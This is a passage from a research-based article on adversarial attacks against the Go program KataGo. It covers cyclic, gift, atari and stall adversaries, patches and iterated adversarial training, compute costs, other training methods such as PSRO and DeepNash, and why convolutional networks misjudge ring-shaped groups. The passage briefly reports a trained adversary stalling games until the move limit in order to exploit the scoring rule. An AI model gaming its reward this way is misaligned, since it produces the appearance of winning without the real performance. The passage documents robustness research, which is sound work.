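The table lists the main results in order. Each adversary used 600 visits, and the third column gives the extra training it received for that attack.

| Network under attack | Adversary | Extra training (GPU-days) | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | None | 32 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
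| May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 1,155 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" cyclic | 1,098 | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | "Continuous" cyclic | None | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | "Gift" | None | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | "Big" cyclic | 293 | 65,536 | 56% |

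Just before KataGo began training on positions from known attacks, the original adversary won 50 of 50 games against a KataGo network with 200 visits. Five months later, the adversary lost all 50 games against the May 2023 network with 32 visits and all 400 against it with 1,600 visits. Even without search, the May 2023 network lost 118 of 2,000 games. Networks of three designs improved at about the same rate relative to the amount of training data.

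Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary, continuing its training from its existing weights, this time against patched networks. After 1,155 GPU-days, it won 188 of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits. It also won 7 of 40 against 100,000 visits, though with so few games the true rate could be from about 7 to 33 percent. It still won by capturing rings but, as *Early adversarial training* notes, it had moved them from the corner to the middle of one side.

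The adversary was winning through the same type of blunder as before, so the weakness had clearly survived, although a 47 percent win rate is too low to give a useful bound on exploitability. The patch did increase the compute needed to exploit the weakness. Wang and colleagues stopped training because of a conference deadline, while the win rate was still rising, and roughly estimated that getting above 90 percent at 4,096 visits would take 10,000 GPU-days. The original adversary had reached 94 percent against the unpatched KataGo after 1,206 GPU-days.

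The fine-tuned adversary also became worse at its original task of beating the June 2022 network. It won 212 of 380 games, compared with 973 of 1,000 before fine-tuning, when that network used 4,096 visits.

To attack the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues continued training the adversary that had attacked the May 2023 network. They trained it against an August 2023 KataGo network, then against newer ones as they came out, and called the result the continuous adversary. The December network had received 3.3 times as much training with seeded positions as the May network, measured by the amount of self-play data since seeding began. It still lost 65 percent of games to the continuous adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting was at least 0.30.

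The continuous adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect the patch left fewer openings for an attack, which pushed the adversary towards a narrower strategy. *Positional adversarial training*, a FAR AI page of annotated games, includes a win against the December network with 65,536 visits. The network had a loose ring around the inner group by move 98 and could still have escaped at move 210, but the adversary captured the ring at move 217.

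### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for an attack that did not use cyclic groups. They took an early version of the original cyclic adversary, from before it had specialised in these groups, and trained it for another 1,697 GPU-days against the December 2023 network. This produced the gift adversary, named for the two stones that its victim needlessly gives away. Including the earlier training, it used about 6 percent as much compute as its victim.

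In a simplified version of the trap, three points lie in a row, with a victim stone on the middle point and the other two empty. The victim's stones surround the left point, and an adversary group surrounds the other two. That group is dead unless it can make another eye.

| Step | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Empty | Victim | Empty |
| The victim adds a stone on the right | Empty | Victim | Victim |
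| The adversary plays on the left and captures both | Adversary | Empty | Empty |
| The victim tries to recapture from the middle | Empty | Victim | Empty |

The last row is identical to the first and nothing else on the board has changed, so the superko rule forbids the recapture. The victim has to play elsewhere first, and the adversary uses its next move to make an eye and save the whole group. The victim could have avoided this by connecting on the left or leaving the area alone.

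Giving away the stones would be pointless even without the superko rule. After the recapture, the board would be the same as before, but it would be the adversary's turn, as if the victim had passed.

In a sample game against the December network with 512 visits, the victim estimated its win probability at 98 percent by move 24. The adversary later placed stones inside the victim's territory that the victim could have captured with correct play. At move 206, the victim first offered two stones, which was harmless at that point. This became dangerous after move 263, when the adversary made one eye for its dead group at the top. The victim gave away two stones there at move 344, the adversary captured them on the next move, and the group had its second eye by move 347. The victim still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side and lost by 10.5 points.

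KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network has an input that marks moves superko currently forbids. That input does not help when KataGo makes the gift, because the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the stones. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule.

In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu suggested that the network had overgeneralised. The choice of superko rule almost never affects which move is best, and similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games, where the moves come in a different order and the gift is harmless. The network may therefore have learned that such gifts are safe without learning the one exception.

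A moderate search can find the mistake because the blind spot is only two or three moves deep. The search applies the rules exactly, so after following the gift and the capture, it cannot play the forbidden recapture. The gift adversary's win rate falls sharply when the victim has more than 1,024 visits. The cyclic traps that worked against long searches were much deeper.

The adversary searched slightly more than its victim, but it did not need this advantage to win. With 64 visits, it won more than half its games against a victim with 512, and even without search it won at least 13 percent. It was highly specialised, however, and won no games against the June 2022 network even when that network had only 4 visits. Wu found that older networks also misjudge positions from its games, so they probably share the weakness but don't let this adversary set up such positions.

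During training, the adversary also learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached a 900-move limit, when the training program scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that it could benefit from stalling in positions it would have lost if the game continued. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses, which reduced the share of such games from 59 to 22 percent. The stalling stopped when they made the penalty larger than the one for the worst normal defeat.

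### Another patch and another cyclic attack

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, this had worked against both. At 4,096 visits, the continuous adversary won 65 percent of its games against the December network but only 3 percent against the May network. The gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. The continuous adversary's results also declined faster than the original adversary's had after the first patch, which took several hundred million training steps to have a large effect.

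Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, again starting from the one that had attacked the May 2023 network. They called it the big adversary because it gets the victim to build an unusually large, oblong ring. After 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, it won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits. Its results were still improving, but the team stopped because training against longer searches had come to require a lot of compute.

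This last step took little compute, but that does not mean the May 2024 network was easier to attack. The big adversary inherited 3,378 GPU-days of earlier training, which brings its total to about 9 percent of the victim's compute. It also won 35 percent of games against the older December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 percent for the continuous adversary. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary had happened to settle on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

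The patches provided some protection. The June 2022 network lost 82 percent of games to the original adversary even with a million visits, while the May 2024 network lost 56 percent to the big adversary with 65,536. But search did not become a much better defence. As the May 2024 network's search grew from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, it gained only about 37 Elo points per doubling, compared with 41 for the June 2022 network.

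### How hard the attacks were for a human to copy

As he had with the original attack, Kellin Pelrine studied the new adversaries' games and tried to copy each attack himself. He played against the December 2023 network throughout so that he could compare the attacks.

| Attack | Most visits at which Pelrine won | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | Several attempts failed at 256 and 512 visits |
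| Continuous cyclic | 512 | Took more than 20 attempts |
| Big cyclic | 4,096 | Worked on the third attempt |

Pelrine could easily create the shapes for the gift attack, but he had trouble getting KataGo to play the gift when it used search. The victim must rate the gift highly enough to play it, yet not search the area deeply enough to find the consequences. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, it plays one of those instead. If there are none, it searches the adversary's local reply more deeply and is more likely to detect the danger. The trained adversary can apparently balance the whole board more precisely than a human. Pelrine also had to keep the score close, because KataGo could sometimes give away a group and still win.

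The continuous attack required a long series of preparations, and many of Pelrine's attempts failed even after he had built the right shapes. In the game he won, he played a move that threatened to capture the valuable tail of KataGo's ring and also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail but failed to save the rest. When the team gave KataGo 4,096 visits in the critical position, it still chose a wrong move.

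The big attack was easier to copy because it mostly involves making the ring large and giving the surrounding stones plenty of liberties. In Pelrine's win, KataGo could still have saved itself at move 232 by attacking one of those surrounding groups and forcing a seki, which would have given it time to capture another group. KataGo played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

These results come from a single strong amateur who already knew the attacks well, so they provide little evidence about how quickly other players could learn them. But they show that a human could still beat KataGo at a superhuman setting after a year of seeding. There is no comparable human result against the May 2024 network.

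### KataGo networks since May 2024

The May 2024 network is the latest one with published results against an adversary trained to beat it, though KataGo already had a stronger network by then. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers released the first network in a larger series, known as b28, on 2 May 2024. Tseng and colleagues chose the last network of the older b18 series because they would have had to update their attack software to use the larger ones.

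In March 2026, KataGo's site published a strong b28 network that an outside contributor had trained mostly on KataGo's public data. A larger network followed in April, and KataGo began using it for self-play. In mid-2026, the project released networks based on transformers, the design behind large language models. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results for cyclic attacks.

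KataGo's public data include the seeded games, so at least some of the newer networks have probably learned from them. It is unknown whether these networks are harder to exploit. KataGo's ratings do not measure this, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which trained to attack another. Attacks succeeded against three earlier networks, which is a reason to doubt that the weakness has disappeared. This evidence is weaker for the new transformers, because they differ more from the networks that researchers tested.

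### Was the dose too small?

An obvious objection to these results is that Wu gave KataGo very little of the training meant to protect it. He started well under 1 percent of self-play games from cyclic positions because he also wanted to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games. By contrast, to teach KataGo a famously difficult Go problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120, he started about 70 percent of self-play games from positions in that problem for a week, as he describes in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*.

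Even a small percentage of KataGo's training games can amount to thousands of games. According to KataGo's site, each game produces about 50 rows of training data, where a row is one position with its training targets. At that rate, KataGo played about 5 million games between the start of seeding and the May 2023 network. If 0.08 percent of them were seeded, that is about 4,300 games. By the May 2024 network, the total would be about 20,000 seeded games at the same percentage, or about 76,000 if the share was 0.3 percent throughout.

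A few thousand games were enough to stop the original adversary. But the defense did not work against attacks that used slightly different rings, even though a human who understands one cyclic attack can usually defend against the others.

Wu attributes this to the enormous variety of cyclic positions. The ring may be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The outcome can also depend on kos, how solidly the ring is connected, and the liberties of every group involved. Wu lists about ten such features, which would give more than 1,000 combinations even if each had only two possibilities. An adversary needs to find only one or two that the network misjudges, and it then gains little by finding others.

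If Wu is right, adding different positions would help more than repeating the same few more often. Results from the later networks support this only weakly. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much seeded training as the May 2023 network and still lost most of its games at 4,096 visits. But the attackers had also improved their methods and could build on earlier adversaries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the additional training.

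Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute, and the later results don't rule this out. Seeding training with attack positions, mostly selected by hand, failed at the scale Wu used. More varied positions would require an automatic way to find new attacks, which is one reason Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo directly against a succession of adversaries.

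## Repeated rounds of attack and defence

The second defence that Tseng and colleagues tested was iterated adversarial training. In each round, an adversary searches for a weakness and the victim trains until it can defend itself. Another adversary then searches for a way past the new defence. After nine rounds, the victim beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but newly trained adversaries still beat it, mostly with further variations on the cyclic attack.

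### How the rounds worked

The starting victim, v0, was the June 2022 network, and the starting adversary, a0, was the original cyclic adversary. In round 1, v0 trained against a0 to become v1, and then a0 trained against v1 to become a1. Later rounds repeated these two steps up to v9 and a9. No victim trained against a9, which served only to test v9.

During the victim's part of each round, 18 percent of its games were against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, and the other 82 percent were ordinary self-play to preserve its general strength. By comparison, Wu first seeded well under 1 percent of games with cyclic positions. Training against an adversary uses games less efficiently than seeding positions, but it does not require a Go expert to choose the positions.

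Tseng and colleagues chose the proportion after fine-tuning the June 2022 network on different mixtures of data. With 80 percent self-play data or less, the network often became much weaker against its former self. With 95 percent or more, it improved more slowly against the adversary. They settled on 90 percent of the data, which corresponds to 82 percent of the games. The victim trains on both sides' moves in self-play but only on its own moves against the adversary, so each self-play game yields about twice as much data:

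$$\frac{2\times 82}{2\times 82+18}\approx 0.90$$

The victim's training stopped when its win rate against the adversary levelled off. The researchers then picked a version by hand, preferring one if the versions just before and after it also did well.

The researchers had no consistent rule for when to stop training the adversaries. In the early rounds, they aimed for a high win rate against a victim with many visits. This later required too much compute, so from round 6 they mostly limited each adversary to around 250 million training steps, but they trained a9 for longer because it was the final test.

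### Why old defences survived

With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it was training on. It rarely reached 100 percent, even though the adversaries played ordinary Go badly. The first victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 GPU-days did not produce the perfect record the researchers hoped for. The victims also remained vulnerable when they searched very little.

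A program that trains only against its latest opponent may forget how to beat earlier ones and cycle through the same strategies. KataGo avoided this because of the way it stores its training data. The network trains on a sample from a sliding window of recent games, which grows with the total amount of data. The June 2022 network already had so much data that its window held 68 million rows. The nine rounds never produced enough new games to push out those from round 1, so v9 was still training on games against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it probably helped.

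The adversaries had smaller data windows and trained for many more steps, so data from one round dropped out of them during the next. The adversaries could still beat earlier victims, which suggests that an attack that works against a victim with several patches usually also works against one with fewer.

### The attacks that beat v9

Tseng and colleagues tested v9 against a9 and two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims. These two better represent an outside attacker, who would have access only to the finished program. All three adversaries used 600 visits.

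| Adversary | Starting point | Total training (GPU-days) | v9's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9 | a8 | 7,337 | 4,096 | 59% |
| a9 | a8 | 7,337 | 65,536 | 42% |
| Atari | Early version of the original adversary | 1,401 | 512 | 81% |
| Atari | Early version of the original adversary | 1,401 | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stall | Original adversary | 2,434 | 512 | 91% |
| Stall | Original adversary | 2,434 | 4,096 | 5% |

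The training provided some protection. The June 2022 network lost 97 percent of games to the original adversary when the network used 4,096 visits, and 72 percent when it used ten million. But extra search did not help v9 much against a9. From 4,096 to 65,536 visits, v9 gained only about 30 Elo points per doubling of visits, compared with about 41 for the June 2022 network against its own attacker. Against the atari adversary, v9 gained roughly 270 points per doubling between 512 and 4,096 visits, so a moderate search was enough to stop that attack.

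Adversaries a1 to a9 all captured rings but set them up differently. The victim's ring surrounded a small living group in a1's games and a very large group in a2's. Adversaries a4 to a6 claimed some territory and then let the victim invade it. The invasion cut off a few of the adversary's stones and completed the ring around them. Adversaries a7 and a8 included kos in the inner group, and a9 built a small diamond of stones, which the victim enclosed in a square.

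According to Tseng and colleagues, these differences hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo's December 2023 network also has the weakness found in v9. Without training against that network, a9 won 66 percent of games against it at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096.

### The bamboo-joint trap

The atari adversary takes advantage of a shape that is normally strong. A bamboo joint consists of two parallel pairs of stones with two empty points between them:

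| | Left | Gap | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Victim | Empty | Victim |
| Lower row | Victim | Empty | Victim |

If the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner plays on the other, which connects the two pairs. Players learn to make this reply almost automatically.

The adversary gets v9 to build a long ring held together by several of these joints. It surrounds the ring while leaving many of its own stones in atari, where v9 could capture them on the next move. Once the ring is short of liberties, the adversary plays into one of the joints. If v9 replies on the other empty point, it fills one of its own last liberties and the adversary captures the whole ring. v9 could have saved the ring by capturing one of the stones in atari.

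This trap resembles one that the original adversary used about two-fifths of the way through its training, before it specialised in rings. The atari adversary's training started from a version saved at that stage, so the trap probably came from there.

The stall adversary also captures a ring, often in the shape of a six-by-six square, but it begins the game by passing several times. When it passes as Black on the first move, v9 could pass too and win immediately because of komi, but a KataGo setting prevented this. With that setting off, the attack fails when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained with the setting off would have found another cyclic attack.

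### The cost in ordinary strength

The nine rounds made v9 about 107 Elo points weaker than the June 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits. Its estimated rating of 5017 is still far above any human's. The adversarial games may not have caused all of the drop in strength, because the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training, such as handicap games and variation in komi.

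The June 2022 network won 66 percent of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits each, more than a9's 59 percent. This gives a higher lower bound on v9's exploitability, 0.32 compared with 0.18. But the June 2022 network wins by playing stronger Go, whereas a9 wins by capturing rings that an amateur could save.

### Eighteen days of attack for each day of defence

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) | Most victim visits in the adversary's training |
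|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed for the victims. The adversaries trained for 3,587 million steps in total and the victims for 256 million. Each adversary had to discover a working attack, while a victim already had one to learn from.

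The ratio is approximate. The first adversary took 703 GPU-days, and the 238 in the table is an estimate of what it would have taken with better settings. The researchers think they could have saved 420 GPU-days in round 4 by starting against the final victim at a very low visit count. Leaving out a9, which no victim trained against, lowers the ratio to about 15 to 1.

Attack takes 18 times the resources of defence in each round, but a defender who uses this method has to supply the resources for both. An outside attacker needs only one attack that works.

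### What "26 percent of the victim's compute" means

Tseng and colleagues report that a9 used 26 percent as much training compute as v9. Their figure for v9 is 28,296 GPU-days, which has four parts:

- 21,681 for KataGo's training up to June 2022
- 2,223 for the original cyclic adversary
- about 4,110 for a1 to a8
- 282 for the nine rounds of training the victim

The figure for a9 is 7,337 GPU-days, made up of the original adversary's training and all nine rounds of attack. About 6,330 of these GPU-days therefore count towards both programs. Other ways of counting are possible:

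| Attack cost | Victim's cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All of a9's training, 7,337 | Everything behind v9, 28,296 | 26% |
| Only a9's last round, 1,005 | Everything behind v9, 28,296 | 3.6% |
| All of a9's training, 7,337 | Victim's training without the adversaries, 21,963 | 33% |
| All of a9's training, 7,337 | Only what the defence added, 6,615 | 111% |

The 3.6 percent figure applies to an attacker who already has a8, which normally only the defender would have. The 111 percent figure means that a9's full training used more compute than the defence had added. The usual 26 percent looks small mainly because KataGo's original training used so much compute, and that training was not designed to stop attacks.

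The atari and stall adversaries are more informative about what an outsider could do. They used 5 and 9 percent of v9's compute, counted in the usual way, and reliably beat it at 512 visits, a superhuman setting. No one has measured how much compute an outsider would need to do the same at 4,096 visits or more.

### Narrow patches or too few rounds?

These results may mean that KataGo learns to stop particular versions of the cyclic attack without learning the general idea, which an amateur can learn from one explanation. Over nine rounds, each victim defended well against the adversaries it had trained on, then lost to a ring with a slightly different interior.

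The other reading is that nine rounds were too few. FAR AI describes defending against a fixed attack as "quick and easy", so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the important variations. The experiment may also have had fewer than nine useful rounds. In rounds 5 to 8, the adversaries trained against victims with at most 64 visits, and a5, a6 and a8 did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a victim learns much from training against such weak attacks.

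The two readings are compatible, because narrow patches would make many rounds necessary. They differ on whether new attacks would run out after a practical amount of compute. If they were running out, each successful attack should take more compute than the one before. There may be a sign of this in the training figures, since a2 took 439 GPU-days to reach victims with 1,024 visits, while a9 took 1,005 GPU-days to reach victims with 512. But the researchers changed the settings and stopping rules too often for a fair comparison.

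If each round took as much compute as these nine did on average, ninety would take about 54,000 GPU-days, roughly two and a half times the compute used to train KataGo up to June 2022. Attacks that need less compute would therefore help a great deal. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training, which they have not tested in Go. This method disturbs a network's internal activity instead of searching for a complete series of moves that makes it fail.

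### Why a failed attack proves little

The adversary a9 beat v5, v6 and v8, even at 4,096 visits, although their own adversaries had struggled against them. Those struggles therefore don't show that v5, v6 and v8 were more robust than v9. Tseng and colleagues think a5, a6 and a8 had probably become stuck improving the first attack that worked a little, when better ones existed.

Progress during training was also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little against strong search for hundreds of GPU-days before suddenly finding a method that worked. In round 7, the researchers had planned to stop after 200 million steps, but the win rate began rising faster at 190 million, so they continued. The atari adversary's results had levelled off when they stopped training it, and they could not tell whether it had reached its limit or was about to make a similar jump.

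An adversary's starting point also seems to matter. The gift and atari adversaries began from the same early version of the original adversary and failed against victims with many visits. Their training curricula also skipped easier intermediate versions of the victim and moved straight to the final one. The continuous adversary and a9 started from later versions that could already beat strong searches, and both succeeded. However, the stall adversary also had a late starting point and failed, while the big adversary succeeded without intermediate victims.

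Differences in training compute fit the results better. The three attacks that worked against patched networks at high visit counts used adversaries with more than 3,600 GPU-days of training, including inherited training, while the three that failed used adversaries with less than 2,500. This is only a plausible explanation, because there are just six cases and several share the same ancestor.

Starting from a stronger network does not necessarily help the attacker. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from the June 2022 network's own weights, its training win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million steps. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless researchers have tried several starting points and used a lot of compute.

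### Training against many opponents at once

Iterated adversarial training produces a series of adversaries, each developed from the previous one. Another option is to train against a varied population from the start. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested a simple version of this in two small games. The victim trained against several opponents that had the same design and goal but different random starting weights. The researchers alternately trained the opponents and the victim, then attacked the finished victim with a new adversary.

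In one of the games, Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. A victim trained through 25 million steps of self-play lost its lead to an adversary that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average. The adversary needed almost twice as many steps to overtake a victim trained with 80 opponents. But this defence took 81 times as much compute as self-play, because every opponent trained for as long as the victim. Adversaries that kept training also eventually won on average.

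Two opponents were enough in the other game, Simple Push, where one player has to work out which of two landmarks is the real target. Adversaries then needed at least as many training steps as the victim, and adding more opponents made no clear difference. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, Go could need many opponents, since the cyclic attack alone has many variations.

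Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, adds opponents more selectively. It keeps a population of strategies and repeats three steps:

1. Play the strategies against each other and record the results.
2. Compute a mixture of them, usually the equilibrium of the game restricted to this population.
3. Train a best response to that mixture and add it to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO starts with only rock in its population, it first adds paper. The best mixture is then paper alone, so PSRO adds scissors, and the next equilibrium is an equal mix of all three. PSRO keeps rock in the population throughout, unlike a learner that responds only to its latest version.

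PSRO reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game if it computes exact best responses and uses the equilibrium of the restricted game in step 2, but this can take a very long time. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any rule that chooses the mixture using only results within the population, there are games in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or first has to add every possible strategy.

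Their own version trains several candidate responses and estimates how much each would improve the population as a whole. The measure is population exploitability, the lowest exploitability of any mixture of the strategies in the population Π:

$$\mathrm{PE}(\Pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi)}\mathrm{expl}(\sigma)$$

Here Δ(Π) is the set of possible mixtures. With only rock and paper available, the best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper, which gives a population exploitability of 1/3. Adding scissors lowers it to 0. In several test games, Zhang and colleagues reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO with the same amount of play.

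PSRO would face the same bottleneck in Go as iterated adversarial training, because step 3 requires training a new adversary every time. The version by Zhang and colleagues needs several candidates per round, so it would have to reduce the number of rounds enough to make up for the extra training.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar used a related method called a league. Its main agents trained against a large population of current and past agents, including some trained only to exploit the others. This made the search for weaknesses part of training rather than a later step. StarCraft II is much too large for anyone to calculate AlphaStar's exploitability, and strong results against human players do not rule out an attack that those players never tried.

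### Aiming directly for an equilibrium

DeepNash, another DeepMind program, tries to approach an equilibrium without training a separate best response in each round. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, developed it for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identities of each other's pieces. Ordinary self-play can cycle endlessly in such games. DeepNash prevents this by changing the reward:

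$$r'(a,b)=r(a,b)-\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+\eta\log\frac{\rho(b)}{\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}$$

The player chooses action *a* with probability π(*a*), and the opponent chooses *b* with probability ρ(*b*). Each has a reference policy, marked "ref". A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than their reference policy does, and η sets the strength of this penalty. The last term applies the same penalty to the opponent, so the game remains zero-sum.

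With this reward, learning settles on a single pair of policies. These become the new reference policies, and the process repeats. In the exact version of the method, the sequence of policies provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash approximates this version with neural networks.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games against strong human players without using search. Perolat and colleagues describe it as robust against opponents that try to exploit it, but that robustness depends on how well its networks approximate the theory. They considered estimating a best response during training computationally intractable in Stratego, and the bots they tested it against had not trained against DeepNash.

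Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in small games, as *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains. In larger games, they must rely on trained attackers. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) made exact calculations practical for five games with millions of distinct situations, including a form of tic-tac-toe in which the players cannot see each other's moves.

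Across 7,000 training runs, neither PSRO nor DeepNash's algorithm did better than carefully tuned standard methods for reinforcement learning in self-play. PSRO usually did much worse, while DeepNash's algorithm came close in a few cases. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games were similar, that they tested only the original PSRO, and that longer training might change the ranking. Even so, with a realistic amount of training, a method designed to find an equilibrium does not necessarily produce a less exploitable player.

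The tuned self-play methods also discourage a policy from becoming too predictable or changing too quickly. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) combined this approach with search in Ataraxos, a Stratego program. They gave Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, 20 games over three weeks to find a weakness. He knew the program would not adapt to him and received a bonus for every win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

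This is a better test of robustness than a normal match, but 20 games against one person are a very small search for weaknesses. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years before a trained adversary revealed the cyclic attack. A similar adversary might find a weakness in Ataraxos that Niemeijer did not.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's method might produce a robust Go program, but they tested neither. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published the results of training a strong Go program with PSRO, a league or DeepNash's method and then training new adversaries against it.

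The methods would address different problems in Go. DeepNash's changes to the reward are meant to prevent cycling during learning, which is mainly a problem in games with hidden information. If KataGo's problem is that self-play rarely produces dangerous rings, a more stable form of self-play might not produce them either. PSRO and leagues deliberately train opponents to find weaknesses, so they are more likely to discover such positions, but they would still need the search that used most of the compute in the nine rounds.

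## Why Go programs misjudge cyclic groups, and whether a different architecture helps

KataGo remained open to new cyclic attacks even after training on thousands of games with rings in them. Researchers have proposed three explanations for why its network misjudges these groups, and each predicts something different:

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points, learn a way of judging groups that fails on loops | A network that can compare distant points directly should judge rings better, even with the same training |
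| Self-play almost never produces large rings in danger of capture | Any type of network trained by self-play should misjudge them, and more examples should help |
| Neural networks in general learn shortcuts that work in common positions and fail in rare ones | Changing the network or the source of its games should not be enough to remove such weaknesses |

More than one of these could be true. The explanation that KataGo's creator, David Wu, favours combines the first two.

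### Counting liberties from stone to stone

Wu gave this explanation in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, a layer typically calculates its values for each point from the 3-by-3 square around it. Information therefore moves only one step per layer, which Wu compared to a game of telephone. To judge a large group, the network has to pass information along the stones through dozens of layers.

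One simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the count from its neighbour and pass on the total. For a row of stones, let ℓ_i be the number of liberties next to stone *i*, and let *m*_i be the count that it passes to the right after *k* layers:

$$m_i^{(k+1)}=\ell_i+m_{i-1}^{(k)},\qquad m_i^{(0)}=0$$

The first stone has no neighbour on its left, so it passes on ℓ_1. The second stone passes on ℓ_1 + ℓ_2, and so on to the end of the row. Another count runs from right to left, and each stone can combine the two counts to get the total. With a correction for liberties that touch more than one stone, the method works for any group without loops, including one with branches.

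Suppose a network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, one stone per layer. A ring has no end, so the total keeps going around and counts the same liberties again. In a ring of 20 stones with 5 liberties, the clockwise total reaches 5 after 20 layers and 10 after 40, and so does the anticlockwise total. A network that added the two after 40 layers would get about 20 liberties instead of 5. An error like this would explain why KataGo leaves a ring undefended when it is about to be captured.

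To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones and liberties it had already included. Wu points out that programmers often forget the same check, so their code works on branching structures but fails on loops. The check would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. The network handles small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because they are very common and a few layers can recognise the whole shape. But Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe occur in less than 0.1 percent of games, so training does little to favour a better method.

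Wu had also edited positions by hand to find the cause of the error. KataGo usually judged a position correctly once the ring was broken, even if the stones still surrounded the group inside. Whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group made no consistent difference. This answered a commenter who doubted the theory because KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group.

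The edited positions show that the loop matters, but not that KataGo counts liberties in this way. Wu presented the counting method as a hypothesis, without direct confirmation. He was more than 70 percent confident in the broader claim that convolutional networks and scarce data together were the main cause. KataGo's network is also not entirely local, because some of its layers use global pooling, which summarises values across the whole board and makes the summary available at every point. The summary can carry information across the board in one step, but it does not identify which stones are connected to each other.

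### Too few rings, or a more general fault

Early results from seeding self-play with cyclic positions support the idea that rings were too rare in training. In the first two months, Wu saw the network's predictions change dramatically for many of these positions. A convolutional network can therefore learn to judge at least some rings when it sees enough of them.

During nine rounds of iterated adversarial training, the victims played nearly a fifth of their games against adversaries that built rings, yet they still lost to new versions of the attack. The scarcity of rings in training games therefore does not fully explain these losses.

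Another commenter on LessWrong argued that a poor architecture could cause what looks like a problem with self-play. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might, after losing to rings in the top left corner, learn to play more cautiously in that corner. An adversary would then switch to the top right, and as the network adapted again, it might forget its first defence. This cycle could continue around the board forever. The nine rounds only partly match this account, because the victims kept their earlier defences.

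Some commenters discussed what the error implied for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same basic concepts. One took KataGo as evidence against it, because the network had apparently learned even a concept as clear as a liberty slightly wrong. Wu replied that there were two simple ways to count liberties, and that ordinary games contain very little data that distinguishes them. A small difference in how easy they are to learn could then decide which one the network adopts. If this is right, similar errors could arise in other types of network, although not necessarily with rings.

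### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the place in KataGo's network where the misjudgement arises. They compared its activations, the values that each layer computes and passes on, in pairs of almost identical positions. Three of the pairs differed in whether the ring was complete, and a fourth served as a control:

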